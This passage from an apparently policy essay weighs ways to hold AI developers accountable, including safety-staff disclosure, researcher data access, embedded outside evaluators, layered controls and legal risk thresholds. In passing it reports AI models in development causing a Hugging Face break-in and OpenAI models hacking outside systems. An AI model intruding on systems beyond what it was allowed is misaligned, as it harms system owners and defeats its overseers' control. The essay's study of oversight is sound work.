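Outsiders can't check the predictions about policy staff and engineers unless developers publish their staff numbers. Governments could require them to do so twice a year, with separate figures for research on future models, release testing, live monitoring, policy and user appeals. The breakdown is essential because a single total, like the one Meta gave the US Senate, can hide a deep cut in one area. Governments would also need to penalize incorrect answers, such as some that X gave in Australia.

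Requiring AI developers to report how many safety staff they employ would be cheap and would make a large cut hard to hide. But staff numbers will become less informative as AI does more of the safety work, so developers should also report how much computing power they use for it. The rule could also add to the paperwork that Citron and Waldman criticise, and a developer could comply just by changing people's job titles. Disclosure is useful mainly as a warning that someone should look more closely.

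### Giving outsiders access

In the United States, platforms voluntarily let researchers use their data, and then several stopped. Belli, who worked on the European rules for researchers' access to platform data, thinks AI is now in a similar position. He compares AI unfavourably with food, for which European law defines what "safe" means and public authorities inspect businesses and take samples.

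A legal right of access would be harder to withdraw than a voluntary programme, though it can take years to have any effect, as it did with X in Europe. Access to chatbot data also raises a privacy problem that public posts did not, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and secrets. Approved researchers could reduce this problem by running their searches on the developer's own systems and taking away only totals, which would be enough to estimate how often users receive a dangerous answer.

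### Placing evaluators inside the company

Researchers who study only released products would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, because the models responsible were still in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) therefore argues that outside evaluators need to work inside the company, with the same access as employees. Apollo would benefit from a rule requiring this, but the example is a good one.

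Anthropic has so far gone further than OpenAI in opening itself to outside evaluators. In October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Under OpenAI's narrower agreements, assessors get access to what each assessment needs. Apollo, one of the assessors, can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how a removal limits its conclusions.

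Mowshowitz gave a fair assessment when he welcomed OpenAI doing this voluntarily but judged that it fell short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access.

More than 100 researchers and other experts set out stricter terms in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have no other significant business with the company, receive no payment that depends on their findings, be able to speak directly to the board, and keep their funding after an unflattering report. This last condition is probably what Sacks meant by "unfireable". Without it, a company could get rid of a critic as easily as Twitter got rid of its council.

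Even a mediocre outside check could be valuable, as the worked example shows. Halving the four layers' miss rates barely helped when there was a 1% chance that all four would be down together. A fifth check that missed half of everything, but did not depend on the same budget or managers, would cut the number of requests getting through from about 100 to about 50. The comparison is loose because outside evaluators don't screen individual requests, but they can notice when a company has let several layers weaken at once.

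Embedded evaluators still need someone to act on what they notice. Amodei cites bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees as a precedent, but a regulator backs those supervisors, while METR has no comparable authority over Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. Evaluators also can't promise that a model is safe. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, considers the science too immature for independent tests to serve as certification, though it thinks the tests encourage companies to try harder.

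### Taking the threshold out of the company's hands

Safety staff foresaw the trouble with Twitter's paid verification and with Grok's sexualised images. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In all three cases, the people who knew about the risks could not stop the work, so better information would not have been enough.

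A legal threshold could give someone that power. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Amodei wanted mandatory testing for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Under Anthropic's proposed rules, as The Decoder summarised them, the government could block risky models. Developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. A rating and assignment system would stop them from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

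This is the only one of these remedies that deals directly with competition. If every developer has to meet the same threshold, none can lower its own to match a competitor's. Developers in other countries could still set lower ones, so the requirement would work better with an international agreement.

It also has the largest drawbacks. A threshold that is sensible today may be badly out of date in a year, and Congress is slow to correct mistakes. An official who can block a model for being dangerous might be tempted to block one for its politics. Sacks's worry about control over AI therefore deserves more attention here than it does with evaluators who can only publish. Large developers might also welcome rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow.

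The US government has so far chosen something much weaker. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company can drop any of the four layers without breaking any law. Sacks, who had attacked the proposal for embedded evaluators eleven days earlier, praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

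If the threshold moved to a single federal agency, an administration that disliked the agency's rules could weaken every developer's safeguards at once, which no single company can do. Amodei's answer, quoted by Mowshowitz, is that federal rules should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that developers should still be liable in court for failing to take reasonable care. This would be more complicated for developers than a single national rule, but some of the other limits would remain if the federal government weakened its own.
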